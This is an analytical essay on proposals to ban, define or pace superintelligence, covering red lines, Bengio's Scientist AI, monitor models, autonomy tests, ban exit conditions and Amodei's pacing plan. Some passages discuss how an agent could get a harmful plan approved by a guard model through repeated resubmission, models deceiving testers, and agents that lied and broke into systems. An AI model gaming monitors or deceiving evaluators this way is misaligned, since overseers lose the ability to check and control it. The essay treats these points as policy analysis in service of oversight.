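| Deception | Be able to mislead designers or regulators consistently about the other four | None |
| Shutdown | None | Systems that people cannot stop immediately after losing meaningful control |

The Beijing line on weapons covers passive advisers as well as agents, so it applies to the chemist's replacement that Aguirre's liability rule might excuse. Before anybody releases a system, examiners can check whether it is able to replicate. But the line on power forbids actions rather than abilities, so nobody can find a breach until the system has acted, and even then its owner could dispute whether it gained power "unduly".

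The Beijing scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show by tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the lines. A later statement from Venice, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, requires them to show this to their national authorities. Showing that a system will never do something is much harder than detecting when it does, so a strict regulator would have to refuse many harmless systems.

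The Global Call has more signatories but is less specific. It asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 without saying what they should be, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* pointed out. Its organisers endorse none of their own examples, several of which concern what people do with AI, such as mass surveillance or delegating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) reports that experts also raised autonomous control of critical infrastructure, but that there was no full consensus on the specific lines it lists.

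The Beijing text requires a human both to approve an AI's improvement of itself and to help with it. The later example requires only authorisation, so a company could let its AI design and train a successor without human help once a manager had authorised it.

Governments have so far preferred a general principle to a list. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published on 21 September, leaders including those of Germany, Canada and Singapore declared that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control". They proposed exploring an international institution that could convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, but named no thresholds. Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration.

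Three days later the campaign's organisers and their allies narrowed their request. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) first demands a limit on recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely, with a threshold that independent experts verify. It still asks governments to open negotiations. In November six governments, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration mentions the risks of growing autonomy and loss of control, and its first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks.

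### AI that explains but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who helped start the IDAIS meetings, wants to build AI that is intelligent but does not act. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* he asks why agents such as those that broke into Hugging Face misbehave. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes an alternative to such agents called Scientist AI. One part would produce theories to explain what people have observed, and another would weigh those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

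Even a machine that only makes predictions might end up steering events. If it forecasts a share's price tomorrow and investors believe it, the forecast moves the price. Training that rewarded accuracy in the real world could then favour forecasts that make themselves come true. Bengio and his colleagues propose a fixed training objective that does not depend on interaction with the world, so that influencing events would not improve the system's score. They would also restrict the system to counterfactual questions, such as what the price would be if nobody read the forecast. They expect these methods to reduce the risk that the system develops goals, but do not claim that it never will.

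They also hope Scientist AI could help people safely build even smarter AI. A rule based on autonomy would allow this because people would remain in charge of the research.

Bengio founded the organisation LawZero in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Much of the interest now is in using it to guard other AI. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that LawZero has made a formal safety case for a non-agentic system that monitors other models, assesses their actions and blocks them. For example, when an agent proposed an action, the guard would estimate the chance of harm and allow the action only if the estimate was low enough.

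Even if the guard has no goals of its own, the agent and guard together are an autonomous system, and the agent can exploit the guard's mistakes. Suppose the guard wrongly approves one harmful proposal in a thousand. If its errors were independent, an agent that submitted a thousand versions of a harmful plan would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. The guard would therefore have to treat repeated attempts as a warning sign in themselves.

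### A short program around the model

A few dozen lines of code can turn a model that answers questions into a system that acts. The code gives the model a goal, prompts it for the next step, carries out that step, reports the result and prompts it again. The model still only answers questions, but the combined system can book a flight or break into a network. Aguirre's definitions cover such cases by counting a system as strongly autonomous if somebody can easily make it act by itself, and as passive only if it would remain so "even under modest modification".

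Few if any capable models seem likely to pass that test. Aguirre cites GPT-4 as a model that is not strongly autonomous, although programmers put this kind of loop around it within weeks of its release. Those early agents mostly failed because they were unreliable. As he notes, a model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task only about half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). At 99.9 per cent, it would complete 98 per cent of such tasks and about half of tasks with nearly 700 steps. (These figures assume that the model cannot correct its own mistakes, though good agents often can.) A developer who only wants more reliable answers will therefore also produce a more autonomous model.

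Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests training models to be poor at planning, or to avoid questions about what to do. Either would make them much less useful, since a doctor who asks how to treat a patient is asking what to do. Users could also rephrase the question. For example, a program might ask which of two emails a supplier is more likely to answer, and then send that one.

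Autonomy therefore depends partly on the model and partly on how people use it, which makes it awkward to regulate. European law on electric bicycles has a similar difficulty. An electric bicycle is legally a bicycle if its motor stops helping at 25 kilometres an hour, but sellers offer kits that remove the limit. Legislators could classify each bicycle by the speed it would reach with a kit, but many ordinary electric bicycles would then become mopeds. If they classified it by how its owner rides it, the police would have to catch offenders on the road. Similarly, if a law judged AI by what a simple program could make it do, almost every intelligent and general model would count as autonomous, and Aguirre's three properties would shrink to two. If it judged AI by actual use, a dangerous model would be legal until someone had already run it autonomously.

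The better choice depends on who holds the model. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for the rapid, regular requests typical of a program and cut them off. It can't do this once it publishes the model's parameters, and Aguirre thinks regulators should assume that people will remove any safeguard they can. It would make sense to judge published models by what others could make them do, and to give more weight to actual use for models that never leave their owner's servers.

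### Approvals that nobody reads

Judging a model by how it is used requires judging how well people supervise it. Suppose an engineer oversees 20 agents that each propose one action a minute, which gives her three seconds to consider each proposal. If she approves them all unread, she has still explicitly authorised every step, but in practice the agents are operating without supervision. The British draft bill discounts "nominal" supervision in one of its two tests, and Aguirre wants people to be deeply involved and to make the important decisions themselves.

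An inspector could check this from the company's records, which would show how long each approval took and how many proposals the engineer refused. A low refusal rate could just mean that the agents' proposals are good, so the inspector should also plant some that the engineer ought to refuse, as airport security services test their staff by adding images of weapons to X-ray screens. If she approved 40 of 50 sabotaged plans, her approval would be a very weak check on the agents.

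To measure what the model itself contributes, the inspector could run it inside the best available program and record the longest task it completes without help. The result would be out of date once somebody wrote a better program. The inspector could also list what the owner allows the model to do, such as spend money, run code or use the internet. Finally, the inspector could give the order to stop and time how long every copy takes to shut down.

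These measurements can give different results for the same model. A model might complete week-long projects in the test, while its owner lets it only answer customers' questions. A weaker model might have access to a bank's payment system and no effective supervisor. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson considers a similar problem for AI research and asks which configurations need stronger safeguards. A rule for configurations can treat these two cases differently, but inspectors must return whenever the owner changes the model's permissions, the program around it or the person in charge.

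## How long the ban lasts and what would lift it

Unlike a ban on all superintelligence, a ban on *uncontrolled* superintelligence would allow a system that could be shown to be under control. Nobody can show this today, so the two bans forbid the same projects. By 2050 they could forbid very different ones, depending on who has to be convinced and by what evidence.

Bans on superintelligence take four forms. A permanent ban, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, forbids superintelligence no matter how safe it becomes. A conditional ban ends when specified evidence exists, and a fixed-term ban ends on a set date. The fourth form only slows development, letting companies continue but making them wait or pass checks along the way.

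Suppose that in 2035 a laboratory finds a method of controlling superintelligence, and half the experts trust it. Under a permanent ban, the laboratory could never use the method. If lifting the ban required expert agreement, the laboratory would have to wait until more experts were convinced. A twenty-year ban that began in 2026 would expire in 2046, and the laboratory could then go ahead even if the other half still had doubts. If the rules only slowed development, the laboratory might need only a few months and an examiner's approval.

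Whether a ban is called "permanent" or "conditional" doesn't reliably predict how long it would last. A later Congress can repeal a "permanent" American law by an ordinary vote, and a conditional ban lasts forever if nobody can meet the condition.

### Security first, superintelligence perhaps later

Advocates of existential security have thought most about what people should do with the time. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. People first reach existential security. They then enter what he calls the Long Reflection, which might last for centuries, and work out what kind of future would be best while avoiding irreversible choices. They start building that future only after this reflection.

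Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. The largest part of that was the risk from AI that does not share human goals, which he put at one in ten. A civilisation that faced a one-in-six risk every century would have only a 16 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Cutting the risk to one in a thousand per century would raise that chance to 99 per cent, but the chance of lasting 100,000 years would still be only 37 per cent. Lasting security requires the risk to keep falling, so a ban would not be enough if its reliability stayed the same over time.

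Ord does not want humanity to give up technology for good, because he thinks that would forfeit most of what it could achieve. He blames the present danger more on a lack of wisdom than on too much technology. By that reasoning, humanity should postpone superintelligence and decide during the Long Reflection whether to build it at all.

Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that if people keep drawing, they will eventually draw a black ball, and that it will very probably devastate civilisation unless the world has left what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can do little to prevent crimes and have no reliable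 way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that almost any action will appeal to someone.

Leaving that condition would take much stronger policing and global government. To show how far this might go, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, monitored by software and officials. He recognises that such a system could serve a tyrant. He also rejects a general halt to invention, which he thinks would do so much harm that it would itself count as an existential catastrophe. He would rather slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones.

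Superintelligence could belong in either group. An uncontrollable one would be a black ball, but in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* Bostrom argued that a safe one could help people manage other dangerous inventions, such as advanced nanotechnology. He preferred superintelligence to come first because nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. Delay therefore carries a risk that is easy to miss in Ord's sequence. People have time to reflect for centuries if they can reach existential security without superintelligence, but if they need its help to get there, they may draw some other black ball while they wait.

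In both accounts, the ban on all superintelligence would end once humanity decided to build it, but the ban on unapproved projects would remain. If humanity agreed in 2100 that one well-run project could go ahead, somebody would still have to stop a careless group from building its own, so this part of the ban has no obvious end.

### Scientific consensus and public buy-in

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that governments should not lift before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, describes this as only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense".

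Other signatories seem to want something closer to a permanent ban. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary", while Yoshua Bengio speaks of what scientists must work out to advance towards them safely. Both men could sign the same wording, but they would presumably disagree about lifting the ban once its conditions were met.

A broad consensus on safety looks distant. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most of that group would have to change their minds for such a consensus to form.

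It is also hard to say what should change scientists' minds. They usually reach agreement about things they can observe, but nobody can observe a superintelligence before building one, so they would have to reason from weaker systems. One useful test would be to have researchers secretly train harmful goals into experimental models and see whether independent teams could find them. Another would be to publish predictions of how each new model will behave before anyone runs it. A theory that passed such tests for ten generations of models would deserve a good deal of trust about the eleventh, unless the eleventh was the first able to recognise the tests and deceive the testers.

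The signatories don't say who would judge whether the conditions for lifting the ban had been met. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations supports, is an obvious candidate. In September 2026 it warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". But somebody would still have to decide which experts count. People who work on AI know the subject best, but they often own shares in the companies that would profit from lifting the ban, and excluding them to avoid this conflict of interest would also remove much of the expertise.

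Public buy-in is easier to measure, but the signatories don't specify which public. In the Institute's own poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, and everybody else would share the risk. The poll also doesn't show how those 64 per cent would answer once scientists agreed. Some would probably drop their objection, while others might still object because they feared for their jobs or distrusted its owner. The second condition therefore covers the danger of the wrong party controlling a safe superintelligence, which the first leaves out.

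### A research record, a monitored project or a date

Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They leave the details open but suggest that the conditions might include several years of alignment researchers successfully solving problems in their field, and an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. The conditions might also include strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. World leaders could also require progress on unemployment and the concentration of power. The American and Chinese members of the treaty's executive council would make the final decision.

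In *A Narrow Path*, Andrea Miotti and others connected with ControlAI call for governments to adopt measures strong enough to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. In that time, countries would build a stable system of international oversight. Scientists would then work out how to measure and predict what an AI will be able to do, so that people could eventually build transformative AI that stays under human control. The end of the 20 years would not in itself make superintelligence safe.

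None of these plans settles who would examine the evidence. Some plausible answers are:

| Condition | Who could certify it | Evidence that could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad scientific consensus (the Statement) | An international scientific panel | Repeated surveys of experts with no stake in the result |
| Strong public buy-in (the Statement) | Voters or parliaments | Clear majorities in most countries |
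| A record of solving alignment problems (Scher and colleagues) | Independent laboratories | Years of correct predictions about new models |
| Controls on misuse and proliferation (Scher and colleagues) | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Failed trial attempts to steal a model or smuggle chips |
| A cautious, monitored project (Scher and colleagues) | Inspectors from rival states | Full access to the site, staff and records |
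| Twenty years (*A Narrow Path*) | Nobody | The date |

The alignment record is the most demanding item. Researchers can build one only by working on capable models, and the treaty restricts training them. They would still have the models that existed when the treaty began. By late 2026 those are good enough to teach researchers a lot, but a record based on them might not carry over to much stronger models. Scher and colleagues also doubt that having AI do the alignment research would shorten the wait. Early AGI may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and a more capable system would have a better chance but would also be more dangerous to build.

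The proposals call for governments to prepare for a ban lasting decades, because nobody knows how hard it will be to learn to control superintelligence. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. If a treaty is designed for a long halt, leaders can still end it early if the research goes well. A short treaty would be harder to extend in its final year, because companies would already be preparing to restart.

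### Slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects a halt but wants AI to advance more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them, and compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. People can learn far more from current models, so he thinks one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

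Amodei changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to contribute heavily to building its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

Amodei and MIRI disagree partly about when extra time is most useful. Amodei wants it when models are close to being dangerous, because researchers can learn the most from them then. MIRI wants everyone to stop well before that point, since no one can tell where it is. Amodei's extra year would be more useful than a year in 2023 would have been if researchers can recognise a dangerous model before it does harm, but otherwise they may spend it working with a system they should never have trained.

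Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

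This reverses the burden of proof in the Statement, whose signatories would forbid superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Amodei would permit development until he is convinced that it cannot be made safe, so work would continue while the question remained unsettled. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Amodei's case for continuing depends on that belief.

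The legislation Amodei proposes is nevertheless stricter than the word "pacing" suggests. According to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh in *AI* (2026), outside testers could block both the training and the release of a model, and companies could not train or deploy more capable models without matching gains in safety. This is in effect a conditional ban that testers apply to one model at a time. If safety research stalled, companies could not train or deploy more capable models at all.

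Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, in which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will begin on its own with a 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström calculates that if it takes six more generations of models to reach the point of no return, Anthropic's rule would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He compares Amodei to a driver who knows the Grand Canyon is somewhere ahead in thick fog and slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

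The legal proposal does better by the same calculation. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to between 12 and 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. This is an upper limit, since people and older models could continue the research during the waits. A fixed wait also has the advantage of slowing development proportionally more if AI development speeds up. A 90-day wait adds about a quarter to a generation that takes a year, but doubles the length of one that takes three months.

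Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved staff from capability research to safety. Parekh notes that Amodei describes these steps as experiments and does not promise to make them permanent. Amodei could therefore end them at any time, and competition would give him a reason to, since he estimates that the leading American laboratories are only a few months apart.

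### Who sets the pace

The idea had reached the United Nations by late September. In his last address to the General Assembly, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to create the conditions for "responsible pacing" (Slodkowski, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, 2026). Donald Trump told the same meeting that the United States rejected global regulation of AI. The next day Amodei promised the Security Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had slowed down before and would do so again. Altman also urged developers not to build systems whose safety they could not adequately assure (Open Magazine, *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN*, 2026). Read strictly, this amounts to a ban on such systems until developers can adequately assure their safety.

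ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models within about a week of calling for a slower pace. The releases show that a promise to slow down commits a company to little unless someone else can check its pace. They don't prove bad faith, because a company can release a finished model and still take longer over the next.

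In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public. A general slowdown would tend to protect its lead. Amodei and Altman both told the Security Council that a few companies should not make these decisions alone, but the agreement that followed leaves them much of the power. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary arrangement of internal controls, audits and board oversight.

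In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre welcomed the speeches but asked every country for enforceable measures, including a halt to recursive self-improvement and a requirement that companies get a licence before development. To get a licence, a company would have to convince an official before it began. Amodei has already let in outside evaluators, who can report what they find, but Anthropic still decides whether to continue until a law like the one he proposes gives testers the power to refuse permission.

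### What a ban without an exit would cost

The most obvious drawback of a ban is that it would delay the good superintelligence might do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die every year, so if superintelligence could save even a small share of them, a delay of decades would mean many millions of preventable deaths. But most advocates of a ban would still allow AI that does medical research, so the ban would hold back only the cures that superintelligence could find and permitted systems could not. Nobody can estimate well how many cures that would be.

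A ban also becomes more likely to fail the longer it lasts. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year that a secret project succeeds, the chance of at least one success would be 33 per cent over 20 years and 64 per cent over 50. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

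An example with invented numbers shows how they might do so. Suppose that building superintelligence now, openly and carefully, would carry a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, while a secret project would carry a 70 per cent chance. Suppose also that waiting another year brings a 2 per cent chance that a secret project gets there first. The wait then adds about 0.02 × (70 − 20) = 1 percentage point of risk, and it is worthwhile if a year of safety research lowers the 20 per cent by more than that. Better inspections would reduce the 2 per cent, so leaders could reasonably wait longer. Scher and colleagues already call a 10 per cent risk unacceptable, half the risk assumed here for the careful project. But by the same reasoning, an indefinite halt makes sense only if research keeps making progress or cheating stays very rare.

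Governments may also tire of a rule that never changes. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling and to review the decision by 1990 on scientific advice. Its scientists later developed a method for setting safe catches, but the members never agreed to use it to allow commercial whaling again. Norway resumed whaling in 1993 under a formal objection, and Japan left the commission in 2019. Those who opposed whaling on principle got a permanent ban in practice, but the commission lost a major whaling country. A superintelligence treaty might not survive a similar departure.

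### What an exit would invite

A condition for lifting the ban gives everyone who wants it lifted a reason to get that condition declared met. Some would do the safety research the condition is meant to encourage, but others would find it cheaper to influence the judges. Karpf reports that Anthropic puts its potential market at $30 trillion, and companies with that much to gain could pay for many reassuring studies. Governments would also be tempted to influence the judges if they thought a rival was about to abandon the ban.

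Biologists have ended a research halt early before. In 1974 a group called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. The following February, at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. Many of those scientists wanted to do the experiments, and they seem to have judged the danger correctly. But they could begin with weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories and tighten the rules if something went wrong, while developers who were wrong about a superintelligence might not be able to correct the mistake.

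If the ban ended on a fixed date, nobody would have to judge when to lift it, but everyone would know when to be ready. Under MIRI's treaty, factories could keep making chips as long as inspectors tracked them. If the world's stock of chips grew by 30 per cent a year, it would be about 190 times larger after 20 years, and a developer could start with a training run far beyond anything researchers had studied. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories instead. Rebuilding might then take a decade or more, both for a country that broke the agreement and for a legitimate project after the ban ended.

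How long the ban lasts also depends on what happens if governments cannot agree. If MIRI's treaty continued until both the United States and China voted to end it, either could keep the ban in place, and the other could escape it only by withdrawing. If the treaty expired unless both voted to renew it, either could end it by not voting. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, when they had a long record of inspections to judge it by. A superintelligence treaty with a fixed term would come up for renewal just as the companies' preparations made leaving most attractive.

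The treaty's executive council could raise the limit on training in small steps, rather than decide all at once whether to lift the ban, and stop whenever a new model behaved in ways its developers had not predicted. This would also produce evidence that researchers cannot get while the limit stays fixed. It works only if danger grows gradually with training, so that some warning signs appear before the limit becomes unsafe.

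## The definitions compared on the same cases, and why they diverge

Two proposals can define what they ban differently and still forbid the same systems. We can check how often this happens by applying all six definitions to the same five cases, leaving aside for now each proposal's other rules.

The pivotal act forbids any AGI project except the enforcer's own. The Sanders–Casar bill's main definition covers AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Section 3 of ControlAI's British draft covers AI that could seriously damage the country by defeating or evading its authorities. MIRI's draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Under the MAIM deterrence regime, rivals threaten to sabotage fully autonomous AI research. Anthony Aguirre singles out systems that combine strong autonomy, generality and intelligence.

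The cases are:

1. **The public model** is the strongest one on sale in December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Suppose its training took 5 × 10^26 FLOP.
2. **The science system** designs proteins and viruses better than any biologist but can do nothing else. Its training took 10^23 FLOP.
3. **The efficient model** has exactly the public model's abilities, but its training took only 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Its human designers needed algorithms about 550 times as efficient as today's, which is a little under six years of progress if efficiency triples every year.
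4. **The research model** is a laboratory's unreleased system, larger than the public model. It proposes and runs AI experiments, and a scientist approves each one before it starts.
5. **The treaty superintelligence** far surpasses people at nearly everything and reliably obeys the international body that built it. Its training took far more than 10^24 FLOP.

Companies built the first four systems, and none of those companies is the enforcer. The treaty body enforces the ban on everyone else.

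| Definition | Public model | Science system | Efficient model | Research model | Treaty superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose project | Caught | Unclear | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Better than humans | Unclear | Missed | Unclear | Unclear | Caught |
| Power over the state | Unclear | Missed | Unclear | Unclear | Caught |
| Training compute | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
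| AI that improves AI | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Autonomy and generality | Unclear | Missed | Unclear | Unclear | Caught |

### Results that look wrong

The ban on AI that improves AI covers none of the five systems, not even the research model, whose only task is improving AI. Hendrycks and colleagues count only fully autonomous research, so a scientist's approval is enough to exempt the research model. The treaty superintelligence is exempt because the definition covers the activity of AI improving AI, and the owner of an existing superintelligence can use it for medicine or weapons design without doing that.

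The treaty superintelligence is controlled in all three senses of the word, at least for the treaty's members. It obeys its operators, several governments supervise it, and no member thinks that the wrong party owns it. Four of the six definitions still forbid it. The British draft would also have the government seek a worldwide agreement that stops every party from developing or operating superintelligence, which would rule out a treaty body that runs one.

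No definition clearly covers the science system, even though that system might help someone start a pandemic. The one doubtful entry depends on how the enforcer carries out a pivotal act. Burning every GPU would stop the science system along with everything else. The monitors Rob Bensinger suggested would intervene only against dangerous AGI projects, so they would probably leave the science system alone.

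The definitions based on human ability, power over the state and autonomy give the same results, but the doubtful cases depend on different evidence under each. For the public model, a court would need to know which humans to compare it with, how much damage its hacking could do to Britain, and whether it matches experts across a broad range of tasks. The answers could easily differ. If the standard is an average adult, the model probably outperforms humans at most tasks, but it may still be unable to threaten a government.

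### The harm that each plan is meant to prevent

The definitions diverge partly because their authors fear different things. For someone who mainly fears losing control of a superintelligence, it hardly matters who owns it. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) points out that nuclear weapons give a country an advantage over its opponents, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. This is why MIRI's cap applies to both the public model and the research model, whichever country they come from.

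A government that fears a rival's dominance cares a great deal about who owns a superintelligence. If a single country built the treaty superintelligence by the same methods, its rivals would have strong reason to sabotage the project, however well that country controlled the system. Shared ownership removes most of that reason.

Fear of misuse leads Hendrycks and colleagues to a different kind of rule. They recall Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise, and the science system could have supplied much of what it lacked. They would keep AI chips and the most dangerous models away from terrorists, and let a technology spread freely where it helps defenders more than attackers. They do not propose to deter states from building science systems. Their rule for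 the science system is about who may have it, so it does not appear in their definition of a recursion.

Differences in the harm feared don't fully explain why the definitions diverge, though. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, attributes both the American and the British bills to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control, yet one bill compares AI with people and the other compares it with the state.

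### Equal abilities, different results

The public model and the efficient model can do the same things, so any definition that depends only on ability has to treat them alike. The compute cap forbids one and permits the other because it uses compute as a proxy for ability, and compute no longer tracks ability as closely as it did.

There is good evidence that training compute tracks ability at any one time. Hendrycks and colleagues report a 96.5 per cent correlation between the logarithm of training compute and benchmark performance for models trained with about 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP, which means compute accounts for about 93 per cent of the variation in performance among them. But these models date from roughly the same period, so the correlation cannot be used to compare a 2026 model with a 2032 model. An inspector who relied on it would be right about most models this year but could still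 be badly wrong about the efficient model.

MIRI's draft targets AI able to destroy humanity and uses numerical limits on training as a proxy for it. That target is close to the British draft's and to the second definition in the American bill, so without those limits the three texts would forbid nearly the same thing. They produce different results in practice largely because MIRI's draft treats unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt at superintelligence.

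### What outsiders can see

The choice of proxy depends on who has to check it. Scher estimates that one H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a medium-sized town. He also thinks that roughly three factories in the world make all the main processors for AI chips. An inspector from an unfriendly country can therefore learn a lot about a rival's computing capacity without having to trust anyone there.

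A scientist's approval of an experiment leaves no such trace. Hendrycks and colleagues think an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. A spy using such a flaw might read the message in which the scientist approved the research model's next experiment, but could not tell whether she had understood the experiment. Under MAIM, whether an attack is justified depends on whether the research is assisted or autonomous, and in a case like this the attacker would have to guess which it was.

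Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually inspect laboratories. It would read their code and commands on the premises and report only whether they were following the rules, so no foreign official would see their secrets. This would help with the research model if both sides trusted the inspecting AI. Each would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with it, which is a smaller version of the problem inspection was meant to solve.

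National inspectors are in a much stronger position. Under the British draft, they could enter a laboratory, copy its records, demand explanations and operate the model themselves. A legislature that can grant such powers can use a definition based on what a system does. MIRI's researchers wrote for governments that distrust one another, so they relied on things that both sides can count.

### How early the ban has to start

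MIRI's cap forbids new models like the public one even though nobody has shown that such a model could destroy humanity. Scher and colleagues accept this because their treaty must not fail even once. The world might not survive a single uncontrolled superintelligence, whereas it has so far lived with the failures of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty has 191 members and has probably limited the number of nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb anyway.

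How much time an early limit provides depends on how much computation a dangerous system would need, which nobody knows. If it would take 10^27 FLOP with today's algorithms and the research ban failed, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would bring it within MIRI's cap in about 6.3 years. The time would be 4.2 years if the true figure is 10^26 and 8.4 years if it is 10^28. A single discovery could also shorten the time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would cut the 6.3 years to 4.5.

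Drafters also differ in how much risk they would accept. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Anyone with a standard that strict would have to start a ban long before the evidence of danger was convincing, and would accept that the ban would also stop many safe models.

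Harsher enforcement, however, calls for clearer evidence of danger. Sabotage could start a war, so a state has good reason to wait until a rival's project clearly threatens it. A court that can send engineers to prison also needs better evidence than an inspector who can only refuse permission for a training run. The cap can apply to the public model partly because the developer usually just has to train a smaller one, which is a mild consequence.

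### What the drafters want to keep

The science system falls outside most of the definitions, partly by design. MIRI's draft leaves research on particular applications unrestricted, Representative Casar wants medical breakthroughs, and Aguirre has high hopes for narrow tools. They all need a definition that does not restrict biology programs, but a program that designs vaccines may also be able to design viruses.

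The commercial stakes give drafters another reason to make exceptions. Scher compares the market for CFCs, worth about $10 billion when governments agreed to ban them, with Nvidia's shares, worth $4 trillion in 2025. Comparing the size of a market with the share value of a company exaggerates the difference, but it would be very large on any measure.

People also disagree about what counts as a benefit. The British draft forbids anyone, including the government, from trying to make an AI materially better at breaking into computers on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at cyberattacks on rival AI projects so that they never need to use missiles. If a British intelligence agency trained an AI to carry out such attacks without human direction, it would help maintain MAIM but would probably commit a crime under the draft. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same conflict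 to defeat any voluntary moratorium based on dangerous abilities, because armed forces often want those abilities.

The benefits of superintelligence itself matter in the case of the treaty superintelligence. The American bill prohibits it permanently, while MIRI's draft prohibits it only for now. One of the draft's possible conditions for ending the ban is a cautious, monitored project, which nearly matches this case.

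### Accuracy and checkability

Definitions based on human ability, power over the state and autonomy account for nine of the ten unclear results in the table. They describe something close to the danger, but evidence that a system meets them is available only after someone has built it, if at all. Training compute produces no unclear results because a developer can calculate it in advance, but it produces opposite results for two equally dangerous models.

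The definition based on AI research also gives a clear result in every case, but only because the description of the research model includes the scientist's approval, which a real observer would not know about at first.

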